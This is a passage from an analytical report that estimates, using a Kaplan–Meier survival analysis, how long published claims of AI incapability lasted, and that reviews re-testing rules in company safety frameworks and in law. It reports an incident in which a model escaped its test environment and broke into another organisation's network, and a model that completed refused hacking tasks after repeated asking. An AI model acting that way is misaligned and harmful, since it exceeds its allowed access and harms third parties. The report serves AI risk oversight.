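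More recent evidence comes from biology. In the exercise where expert teams wrote reports with help from Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model cited papers that were only loosely relevant and overestimated the originality of small variations on existing work. These mistakes resemble those that METR described, although biology is not AI research.

Training may explain why models' judgement about which experiments to run lags behind their skill at programming and mathematics. The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. In those fields a computer can check whether an answer is correct, so it is easy to reward a model for correct answers during training. Researchers have no such automatic check for whether an experiment was worth running, and they may not know for months.

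This makes judgement hard to test as well as to train. METR has begun trying to test it, using Sunlight and a collection of conceptual arguments that people have rated for quality. Until such tests work well, the first public sign that a model has good research judgement may be that its developer starts improving its models even faster.

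## How long the claims lasted

Of 13 published claims about what current AI models, or a developer's best model, could not do, seven had ended by 6 December 2026. Six of those seven lasted about five months or less. The table lists the 13 in order of publication, followed by five claims about one named model. A plus sign marks a claim that had not ended. When only the month of an event is known, the count uses the 15th, so a lifetime with two such dates could be wrong by up to a month.

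| Claim | Made | Ended | Ending | Days | Ended by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a biological attack is beyond existing language models (RAND) | January 2024 | Stands | – | 1,056+ | – |
| AI systems cannot profitably survive and replicate on the internet (Clymer and colleagues) | March 2024 | Stands | – | 996+ | – |
| Models do badly at high-school hacking exercises (Google DeepMind) | March 2024 | December 2024 | Unsupported | 275 | Mostly scaffolding |
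| No model is very good at exploiting simple flaws (Meta) | 18 April 2024 | 20 June 2024 | Overturned | 63 | Scaffolding |
| Best model gives novices no serious help with biological weapons (Anthropic) | 24 February 2025 | 22 May 2025 | Withdrawn | 87 | New model |
| Best model gives novices no serious help with biological weapons (OpenAI) | 25 February 2025 | 17 July 2025 | Withdrawn | 142 | New model |
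| Best model is below High for hacking (OpenAI) | 18 November 2025 | 5 February 2026 | Withdrawn | 79 | New model |
| OpenAI's models will not speed up research tenfold within six months (METR) | 19 November 2025 | Expired 19 May 2026 | – | 181+ | – |
| Best models struggle to copy themselves to other computers (AISI) | December 2025 | May 2026 | Overtaken | 151 | New model |
| Best model is below the threshold for new biological weapons (Anthropic) | June 2026 | Stands | – | 174+ | – |
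| Anthropic's best model probably cannot fully automate AI research (METR) | June 2026 | Stands | – | 174+ | – |
| Best model is below Critical for hacking (OpenAI) | 9 July 2026 | 1 September 2026 | Overtaken | 54 | New model |
| Best model is below the threshold for AI research (Anthropic) | 24 July 2026 | Stands | – | 135+ | – |
| GPT-4 probably cannot sustain itself (OpenAI) | 14 March 2023 | Stands | – | 1,363+ | – |
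| GPT-4 is no better than existing tools at exploiting flaws (OpenAI) | 14 March 2023 | April 2024 | Overturned | 398 | Scaffolding |
| Four tested agents are far from able to replicate (METR) | 1 August 2023 | Stands | – | 1,223+ | – |
| GPT-4 gives at most mild help with biological threats (OpenAI) | 31 January 2024 | Stands | – | 1,040+ | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 shows no sign of developing new offensive abilities | 22 September 2026 | Stands | – | 75+ | – |

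Each assurance a company gave about its "best model" also has a narrower version that covers only the model it released that day. Those narrower claims all still stand. The table excludes them so that no document is counted twice.

Anthropic's claim about AI research looks the least secure of those that still stand. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic told investors in early November it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

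Better scaffolding ended three claims, all in 2024. New models caused all five endings since then, partly because evaluators now give models better tools. Another reason is that companies review their claims when they launch a model, so they usually withdraw claims on launch days. OpenAI released five flagship models between 11 December 2025 and 9 July 2026, according to Epoch AI's data, an average of one every seven or eight weeks. OpenAI's two hacking claims lasted about eight and eleven weeks, so these lifetimes partly reflect the release schedule.

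### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

The seven claims that ended had lasted 122 days on average. This average underestimates how long such claims last because it excludes every claim that is still standing. Treating those claims as if they had ended on 6 December would also be wrong, since nobody knows when they will end.

Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Their usual solution is an estimate that the statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. It uses each case for as long as anyone could observe it, then removes it from the count without treating it as a failure. The formula is

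S(t) = ∏ (1 − d/n)

where S(t) is the share of claims that last longer than *t* days. The product has one factor for each age, up to *t*, at which a claim ended. In each factor, *n* is the number of claims still standing and under observation just before that age, and *d* is the number that ended at it.

The calculation uses only the 13 claims about current or best models, because a newer model cannot end a claim about a named older one. The first claim ended at 54 days, when all 13 were under observation, so S, the estimated share of claims that last longer than a given age, is 12/13, or 0.923. One of the remaining 12 ended at 63 days, which lowers S to 12/13 × 11/12, or 0.846. Two more ended at 79 and 87 days, leaving nine. Anthropic's claim about AI research is only 135 days old, so it leaves the count at that age without lowering S. The next claim ended at 142 days, when eight remained,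 so S is multiplied by 7/8.

| Age (days) | Under observation (*n*) | Ended (*d*) | Factor | S(t), withdrawals as endings | S(t), withdrawals as lost from view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 13 | 1 | 12/13 | 0.923 | 0.923 |
| 63 | 12 | 1 | 11/12 | 0.846 | 0.846 |
| 79 | 11 | 1 (withdrawn) | 10/11 | 0.769 | 0.846 |
| 87 | 10 | 1 (withdrawn) | 9/10 | 0.692 | 0.846 |
| 142 | 8 | 1 (withdrawn) | 7/8 | 0.606 | 0.846 |
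| 151 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 0.519 | 0.725 |
| 275 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.346 | 0.484 |

The median lifetime is the age at which S first drops to half or less. If withdrawals count as endings, the median is 275 days, or about nine months, although S had almost fallen to half by 151 days.

Counting a withdrawal as an ending is debatable, since nobody proved the withdrawn claims false. The last column therefore treats the three withdrawn claims as lost from view on the day of withdrawal, as a medical trial would treat a patient who moved abroad. The median is still 275 days, but the share of claims standing after 151 days rises from 52% to 73%. The medians agree only because three claims were still under observation at 275 days, and one ending among three cuts either curve by a third.

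The last column probably overstates how long the claims lasted. The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that claims that drop out of the data would have failed at the same rate as those that remain. Companies tend to withdraw a claim when they expect it to fail soon, so the withdrawn claims were probably closer to failing than the rest.

Several defensible changes to the table would bring the median down from 275 days to 151, with withdrawals still counted as endings:

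- Dropping Google DeepMind's claim, whose ending is the hardest to classify. If withdrawals then count as lost from view, the curve never reaches half at all.
- Treating Anthropic's claim about AI research as ended on 5 November, when METR published its estimate of the acceleration.
- Using the broad readings of three statements instead of their exact wording. Many people took Fang and colleagues to mean that GPT-4 could not exploit unknown flaws (about 61 days), Google to mean that models could not find flaws in real software (134 days), and RAND to mean that models offered nothing beyond the internet (about 762 days).

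The table supports a median of between five and nine months, and I would not trust a more precise figure. Greenwood's formula, the standard way to calculate the error in a Kaplan–Meier estimate, gives a 95% interval of about 24% to 80% for the share of claims that still held after 151 days.

Including the five claims about named models would raise the median to 398 days, but that does not make such claims safer to rely on. Researchers have little reason to retest GPT-4 with 2026 tools, so a false claim about it could easily go undetected.

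### Why the figure is rough

People write about claims that failed, so a claim that nobody disputes and that stays true for two years is easy to miss. Missing such claims could change the estimate a lot. If 13 more claims had outlasted 275 days unnoticed, the share surviving to that age would be 72% instead of 35%, and there would be no median to report.

The end dates are probably late, because they come from published tests. AISI's claim about copying lasted 151 days if it ended with Palisade's experiments in May 2026. But the best-performing model in those experiments, Claude Opus 4.6, came out on 5 February. If the claim ended with that release, it lasted 52 days.

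It is even harder to tell how long OpenAI's claim of 9 July about the Critical level lasted. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes an incident from that month in which an AI model found new vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network. Booz Allen, a contractor that sells cybersecurity services, regards this as the point at which a model completed a whole attack on its own in the real world. Whether the incident also ended OpenAI's claim depends on how hardened that network was. If it did, the claim lasted three weeks at most.

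The durations depend just as much on the start date. Companies repeat the same assurance with every release, and each duration in the table starts from one document. OpenAI's assurance about biology lasted 142 days counting from the deep research card, but 308 days counting from 12 September 2024, when OpenAI said much the same about o1-preview. Counting from a late repetition makes a claim look short-lived, even if it had been true for years.

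The endings are also not independent. All three endings caused by scaffolding involved versions of GPT-4. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which together ended two of the later claims, came out on the same day. Greenwood's formula treats the claims as independent, so the interval understates the uncertainty.

Some claims are too vague to be proved false. In 2024, Meta wrote that language models were unlikely to "disrupt" attack and defence, and Google wrote that they needed substantial progress before they would "meaningfully" affect security researchers' work. Neither company said what would count as disruption or a meaningful effect, so the table leaves out both claims. RAND's claim is more specific, but it has stood for almost three years mainly because nobody has repeated the exercise with newer models. Counting it as still true makes the estimate of how long claims last too long.

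Some of these errors make the lifetimes too short and others make them too long. It isn't clear which dominate.

### How fast the models improved

Measuring the models directly avoids most of these problems, since nobody has to decide when a claim stopped being true. The best-known measure is the time horizon. Estimates of its doubling time have steadily shortened since METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

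| Source | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original study | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months |
| Greenblatt | 2024 | About 6 months (185 days) |
| Greenblatt | First part of 2025 | About 4.4 months (135 days) |
| Kinniment and colleagues | November 2026 estimate | About 3.6 months |

The middle two figures come from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), and the last comes from Kinniment and colleagues. The change is larger than it looks because a quantity that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold.

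Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index also suggest a speed-up. Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. Models without such reasoning gained 6 points a year. The index does not use human working times, so any errors METR makes in measuring them don't affect it.

Those errors seem to have fairly little effect on the doubling time. METR normally treats the human time for each task as exactly known, even though few people succeeded at some tasks and nobody succeeded at others. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. In every version, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, or about 11 days for a doubling time of 3.6 months.

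The horizons were much less stable than the growth rate. Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles, but the time between doublings stays the same. The growth rate could still be biased if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data from METR.

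Some doublings of the time horizon can be harder than others, even when the doubling time is constant. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in earlier years may have come from models moving through this easier range. The best models passed 30 minutes well before 2026, so this cannot explain the most recent speed-up.

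METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method beyond software to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer, using rougher data. According to METR, time horizons in different areas follow similar exponential trends but are at very different levels. AI's ability to do a dangerous task in another field could therefore be years behind its ability in software and still improve at a comparable rate.

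Because METR can no longer measure the best models directly, some people estimate their time horizons from Epoch AI's index. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks these estimates are too high. Naam compared such estimates with data that OpenAI and Google had published on their internal work. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted.

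This is a serious objection to using benchmark horizons for ordinary office work. It matters less for hacking, where an agent can check whether an exploit worked, much as it can in METR's tasks. Laboratory biology is closer to the messy work that Naam describes. The record of claims fits this distinction reasonably well. Models demonstrably did what three of the hacking claims had ruled out. In biology, both claims that ended were withdrawn as a precaution, and the one large laboratory trial found that models gave novices little help.

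If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows 2.6 to 5.7 times over a median claim lifetime of 151 to 275 days (about 1.4 to 2.5 doublings). At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, it would have grown only 1.6 to 2.5 times. The two kinds of evidence are at least compatible. A claim made when models were within a factor of about five of a dangerous ability would usually fail within a year, and the companies' own warnings suggest that models were even closer than that when many of the claims were made.

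### How quickly tests stop being useful

Claims based on a low test score also depend on how long the test stays hard. That time seems to vary, but it has been short in recent examples. The best score on FrontierMath rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of games at its basic difficulty (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

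Something similar happened to METR's time-horizon tasks between November 2025 and May 2026. In March, Cotra pointed out the further weakness that the human times for the long tasks are more often guesses than those for the short ones.

These cases are well known, so they were probably faster than average. A high score can also come from a faulty test. Three of the four benchmarks that Epoch AI had recently graded were flawed, and four more provided too little information to grade. Still, the six to nine months from a middling score to saturation roughly matches the upper end of the estimate for claims, as one would expect if developers base their claims on such tests.

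Low scores are also easy to misread. Todd admits overlooking that, when progress is exponential, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. A model that scores 5% on a test of dangerous ability is three doublings away from 40%, though its developer may feel that 40% is a long way off.

### What forecasters expected

In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including some of Todd's own. Nearly everyone had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thought that anyone who took what company leaders predicted for the next six months and expected it in six to 18 months would have done well.

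The forecasts of METR's time horizon at 80% reliability are the most relevant to incapability claims. Most forecasters expected the time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and models reached that in April. Todd had predicted six hours, which still looked about right in October. But on FrontierMath, Todd had predicted 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, and models scored 94% in September, more than three years earlier than the forecast implied.

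The least accurate forecasts were about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem like those with a Millennium Prize. Todd dates the first such solution to September 2026, and had earlier estimated a 7% chance of one by December 2027.

Todd's explanation is that nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster growth since 2024 would continue. Many people, including Todd, assumed growth would fall halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Evaluators who write that a model is far from some threshold also have to guess whether fast growth will continue, and they seem likely to underestimate it too.

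Forecasters did not always underestimate AI. Most correctly predicted that it would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. In the Active Site trial, forecasters and experts greatly overestimated how much models would help novices in a laboratory. Forecasters tended to underestimate what models could do on a computer, but in these cases they were either more accurate about the effects on the physical world and the economy or overestimated them. This review was also done by one person, who chose which forecasts to score and had made some of them.

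### The delay before anyone can download the ability

Most of the lifetimes in the table are for models that run on their developers' servers, where a developer can still add safeguards after a claim stops being true. A second period then begins, lasting until a model with the same ability has downloadable weights.

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimated on 16 October 2026 that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. The estimate compares scores on a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only cybersecurity, where the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported the same month that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly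 $1,000 each.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had found a somewhat shorter delay in the summer. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On simulated networks, it matched one from almost seven months earlier. During most of 2025, the delay had been six to ten months. The researchers had not tried especially hard to get the most out of the open models, so the true delay may have been slightly shorter. Safeguards made little difference, since the one model that occasionally refused a task, DeepSeek V4-Pro, did it after being asked again a few times.

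The two estimates use different tests, so they don't show that the delay grew between July and October, though a longer delay is plausible. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, from the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat them. Open models six to seven months behind in mid-October would be level with closed models from March or April, so it is uncertain whether any had matched those jumps by mid-October.

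The delay is shorter for general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the score of the best open-weight model on 3 December and looked up when a public closed model had first reached it. That was 93 days earlier for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 177 days earlier for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. These gaps grow by a day each day until somebody releases a better open model, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

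Other estimates of the general delay are close to four months. Epoch AI found an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimated about 4.4 months from a fit to METR's time horizons. In that fit, the horizons of open models doubled every 3.9 months and those of closed models every 5.5, which would mean that open models were catching up.

All of these figures may be too low. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points, which it compared to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released eight and a half months apart. One likely reason for the mismatch is that closed models improve in jumps. The first closed model to match or exceed an open model's score often exceeds it by a lot, which makes the open model seem more up to date than it is.

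The choice of test affects the measured delay even more. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a delay of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not. Dangerous tasks are more like the private tests, because an attacker's target is not in anybody's training data. The hacking estimates of six to seven months are therefore a better guide to misuse than the general estimates.

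The delay for hacking, six to seven months, is about as long as the claims lasted. If it holds, by March or early April 2027 anyone will be able to download a model that matches the hacking abilities OpenAI announced for GPT-6 Astra on 1 September 2026. Raschka also points out that companies may reach a given score privately before they release anything. That makes the delay look shorter to outsiders than it is, but it doesn't postpone the date the weights become public.

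## 2023 to 2026: re-testing rules in company frameworks and law

How soon a developer notices that a claim has ended depends largely on when it has to check again. Between 2023 and 2026, the longest wait that companies and lawmakers allowed ranged from three months to no limit. By the Kaplan–Meier estimate, about 31% of claims had ended within three months, 48% within six and 65% within a year, though these figures have large margins of error. Over those years, the leading companies moved from fixed test intervals to rules that leave more to their own judgement. Under the main rules, no claim lapses automatically when a check is overdue.

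### Effective compute

Anthropic (2023) published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to test its models "after every 4x jump in effective compute", including during training, and "every 3 months to monitor fine-tuning/tooling/etc improvements".

Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the amount of computation that training a model would have needed without improvements in training methods. Suppose a developer trains a new model with twice the computation of the last one, using methods that need half as much computation for the same result. The new model has four times the effective compute, so a test is due.

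Developers cannot measure effective compute directly, so Anthropic planned to infer it from a model's performance, such as its error in predicting unseen text.

This approach detects improvements made in training but misses most of those made afterwards. Giving a model a debugger or a team of helper agents does not change its weights, so its error in predicting text stays the same. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo went from failing Meta's buffer overflow tests to solving all of them with no increase in its effective compute. The approach also misses gains from longer reasoning. AISI found that a larger token budget can greatly lengthen a model's hacking horizon without further training.

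Anthropic's 2024 plan was to track effective compute during pretraining, the first stage of training. Developers usually teach extended reasoning later, in training that also changes the model's weights. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, a model that gains extended reasoning or learns to operate a computer may need its own assessment even if it looks weaker on traditional benchmarks. A rule based only on effective compute would not prompt that assessment. Only the three-month rule covered improvements of this kind.

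Other companies chose different multiples. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for testing as often as necessary, including after every doubling of effective compute or major algorithmic breakthrough. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

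These multiples are easier to compare as lengths of time. Anthropic's 2024 policy cites estimates that training compute for leading models had grown 4.2-fold a year since about 2018, and that better algorithms multiplied its effect by a further 2.8 a year. Together, these raise effective compute about 11.8-fold a year, so it takes 12 × ln(*k*) / ln(11.8) months to grow by a factor of *k*.

| Framework | Multiple that triggers a test | Time to grow that much | Calendar limit |
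|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2 | 3.4 months | None |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4 | 6.7 months | 3 months |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6 | 8.7 months | 3 months |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 4 | 6.7 months | 6 months |

About 31% of claims would have stopped being true before OpenAI's trigger required a re-test. For the fourfold and sixfold triggers, the share would have been about 48%, so the three-month limits were the stricter part of those two frameworks.

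One advantage of compute triggers over a fixed schedule, such as testing every six months, is that they prompt re-testing more often when progress speeds up.

### The sixfold buffer

A long interval between tests is less risky if the tests give early warning. In 2023, Anthropic designed its tests to give a warning before a model reached the level of ability the company was worried about. It aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, deliberately larger than the fourfold interval between tests.

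If a model falls just short of the test's threshold, its effective compute can grow almost fourfold before the next test. This leaves a factor of 1.5 (6/4) within the sixfold buffer for all other improvements. Anthropic later estimated informally that improvements after pretraining, such as fine-tuning and scaffolding, were equivalent to increasing effective compute about threefold a year, or 1.32-fold over three months. Together, the two increases come to about 5.3-fold (4 × 1.32), so the buffer was just large enough.

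Anthropic's buffer was not large enough to cover a major new technique, since most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues examined improved models more than a fivefold increase in training computation would. Anthropic promised to test with methods close to its best, so the buffer would not have to cover techniques it already used, but a technique invented a month after the test could have used up nearly all of it.

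Anthropic's definition of a dangerous model included any model that known techniques could make dangerous for less than 1% of its total training cost. For a model that cost as much to train as GPT-4, that would be about $500,000.

Under the 2023 policy, if Anthropic discovered that a model already in use could pass the tests after all, it would stop supplying the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. Anthropic expected that the buffer would usually avoid the need to withdraw the model completely.

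### The missed deadline

Within about a year, Anthropic missed its own three-month deadline by three days on one round of tests, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). The company said the delay had let its teams improve their elicitation, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work.

The log lists other shortfalls from the same year. Some tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, Anthropic did not design the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It considered the risk from each of these lapses minimal.

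Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect that October, set a new rule requiring a full assessment when a model had four times the effective compute of the last one fully assessed, or when "six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods" had accumulated. Anthropic counted calendar months because it had no better way to measure such improvements. Under the policy, "no further testing is necessary" for a model that meets neither condition.

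Anthropic's explanation for the longer interval is plausible. Meta's claim about hacking failed in 2024 because of how Meta had tested, and repeating the same test every month would not have helped. But finishing three days late is a weak reason to double the interval. Anthropic estimates that improvements after pretraining are worth a threefold increase in effective compute per year, or about 1.7-fold over six months. Multiplied by a fourfold increase in effective compute, that makes 6.9-fold, which is more than the old buffer.

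Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in the same revision, writing that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to set a precise buffer. Instead, its staff would informally forecast how much better a model would do by the next round of tests. They would also leave headroom in case someone stole the model in the months after testing, or customers modified it in that time through Anthropic's fine-tuning products. The policy does not specify how much headroom.

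Anthropic aimed to finish each assessment within about a month of the trigger, so a claim could go seven months without a new decision. By then, about 48% of claims no longer held.

The 2024 policy was stricter about the burden of proof. Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. It did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. This rule came close to giving claims that a model was below a threshold an expiry date, but it applied only when an assessment failed to support the claim, not when an assessment was late.

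METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers not yet at the frontier, combines the same two triggers, a fourfold increase and six months. It adds that the developer should state how much further it could scale up the model before the claim no longer holds, and that an outside organisation should review the reasoning.

### Rules without a clock

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of 12 companies, nine of which have rules on when or how often to test. Some still set a calendar limit. Microsoft runs a first check "at least every six months" to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. The South Korean company Naver aims to test for loss of control every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. About 31% of claims that models cannot do a dangerous task had stopped being true within three months,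 and 48% within six.

OpenAI's 2025 framework has no such limit and applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold existing safeguards do not cover. Examples include each frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, a major advance in agents, a change such as publishing a model's weights, and an update to an existing model whose abilities have increased unexpectedly. None of these examples covers an outsider who builds better scaffolding around a model that OpenAI has not changed.

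OpenAI regards any one-time test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may prove able to do, because scaffolding keeps improving. It therefore tests with the best scaffolds available at the time, but doesn't add a numerical margin for later ones.

In practice, OpenAI often tested new models because it released them frequently. Those tests could show when the claim that its best model could not do a dangerous task had stopped being true, but not whether an older model had become more dangerous with better tools.

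The third version of Google DeepMind's framework, current in December 2025, also ties new assessments to changes in the model. After the first release, DeepMind assesses a model again if it has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". This duty ends when DeepMind retires the model or deploys a more capable one. The framework sets no calendar interval to compare with the measured lifetimes of claims.

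The cut-off could leave an old claim unexamined while people still rely on it. Suppose DeepMind releases a model without special safeguards because the model is too weak to help with hacking, and later releases a stronger model with safeguards. If somebody then finds a scaffold that makes the first model dangerous, the rule does not call for a new assessment of it, even though it has no special safeguards.

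Amazon re-tests a deployed model before any major update that could improve its abilities, so it sets no deadline for re-testing a model that it leaves unchanged.

Some developers also base a claim about one model on a claim about another. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, presumes that its model is below a threshold if it scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than another organisation's model that was definitely below that threshold. The Frontier Model Forum lists such comparisons among the common methods. They save a lot of work when a model is clearly weak. But if the claim about the older model is overturned, every claim based on it loses its support, possibly without giving any developer a reason to test again under its own rules.

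### Reports in place of tests

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The version that took effect in July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), no longer includes the fourfold trigger. The company instead promises a risk report "every 3-6 months", covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Anthropic (2026) still listed this version as current on 2 December.

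Each report describes the situation on a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. Just before the next report comes out, the latest information in the old one could therefore be seven months old, and about 48% of claims had ended within seven months. Models also improve faster than they did when Anthropic first chose a six-month interval. The time horizon of the best models now grows about 3.2-fold in six months, compared with twofold in 2024.

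Anthropic must also publish an analysis between reports when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. It must do the same within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than those models, from misalignment or automated research. This second rule improves on the older frameworks for outsiders, who would otherwise hear nothing about a model until its release. But both rules apply only to new models, so Anthropic can wait until the next scheduled report to cover a better scaffold around an old one.

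The scheduled report has to cover every publicly available model, so old claims at least come up for review. Anthropic has to present test results for each model, but the policy does not require new tests, so a report could meet the schedule by repeating an old score.

The thresholds have also changed between checks. Anthropic revised its threshold for AI research in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July wording, a model could stay below the threshold even if AI was making research dramatically faster than it would be without AI, as long as the overall pace of progress was steady or slowing. Anthropic argued that a steady pace is evidence that the trend will continue, not that it will accelerate, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". That may be a good reason to change the definition, but it means that a statement in August that a model was below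 the threshold could not show that a statement from March still held.

### How outsiders rate the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 company frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%.

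These scores cover much more than re-testing, but two findings bear on it directly. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. Testing more often is of limited use if nobody has decided what result would count as a failure.

The frameworks were weakest in risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds. Even the best practices combined would have scored only 39% there. Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds should include safety margins, because dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly. They also point out that better scaffolding can make new safeguards necessary even when the model has not changed. Most triggers in the 2025 frameworks would not cover such a case.

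Stelling and colleagues also found that companies had weakened some commitments without a clear justification. Anthropic also weakened a commitment when it lengthened its testing interval in 2024, but it published its reasons, so outsiders could judge them. The scores depend on the reviewers' judgement and measure only companies' written commitments, so a company could do better or worse in practice.

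GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* gives a more favourable view of the 2026 rewrite. GovAI welcomed the risk reports for increasing transparency, but noted that they still rely largely on Anthropic's own reporting. It thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow. It also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

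### What the law requires

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to large developers directly. Their triggers for re-testing differ considerably.

| Rule | What triggers an update | By when | What happens to the old claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, event | Reasonable grounds to think that the case for the model's safety no longer holds | No fixed number of days | Stands until replaced |
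| EU Code, schedule | The model is among the company's most capable on the market | Normally every six months | Stands until replaced |
| California, public report | A new model, or a substantially modified one | On or before the day of deployment | Stands indefinitely if the model does not change |
| California, internal use | The passage of time | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Stands until replaced |
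| New York, as passed in June 2025 | The passage of time | Yearly review of the safety protocol | Stands until replaced |

The EU Code deals best with improvements made after testing. Between full assessments, a company must run lighter tests at trigger points it defines, which can depend on time, training computation, inference computation or what the model can access. The Code therefore covers improvements that effective compute misses. Each scheduled update also requires a full new risk assessment with state-of-the-art elicitation, so a company should not be able to meet the requirement with old scores.

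A result like Google's with GPT-4 Turbo could also trigger an immediate update if the company judged that the result had "materially undermined" its case for safety. Without such a result, the six-month limit applies, which is about as long as half of the claims lasted.

The Code also requires a company to act before going any further with a model if it can reasonably foresee that the model's risks will soon become unacceptable. But the company sends the updated report to the EU's AI Office, so members of the public who rely on the original claim may never learn that the company has revised it.

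In California, a developer has to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. No later deadline applies if the model stays the same, so the published claim can remain in place for longer than any of the measured lifetimes. Whether an updated model needs a new summary depends on whether the update counts as a substantial modification, which is unclear for cases such as the later version of Mythos Preview, which kept the same name.

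California's rule on internal use is faster on paper. The developer sends summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, by which time about 31% of claims would have ended, but it may propose another reasonable schedule.

California can also fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework. This could turn a company's promised interval into a legal duty, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. Companies can keep their voluntary promises separate from their legal ones. Anthropic, for example, describes its scaling policy as voluntary and handles legal requirements that differ from it in other documents. A risk report that is late under that policy would therefore not necessarily break California's law.

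New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version required developers to review their safety protocols every year to account for changes in what their models could do. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will also have to report safety incidents within 72 hours. An incident can show that a claim was false, but only after something has gone wrong. A yearly review is too slow to prevent that, because about 65% of claims had ended within a year.

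## How to set an expiry date for a claim

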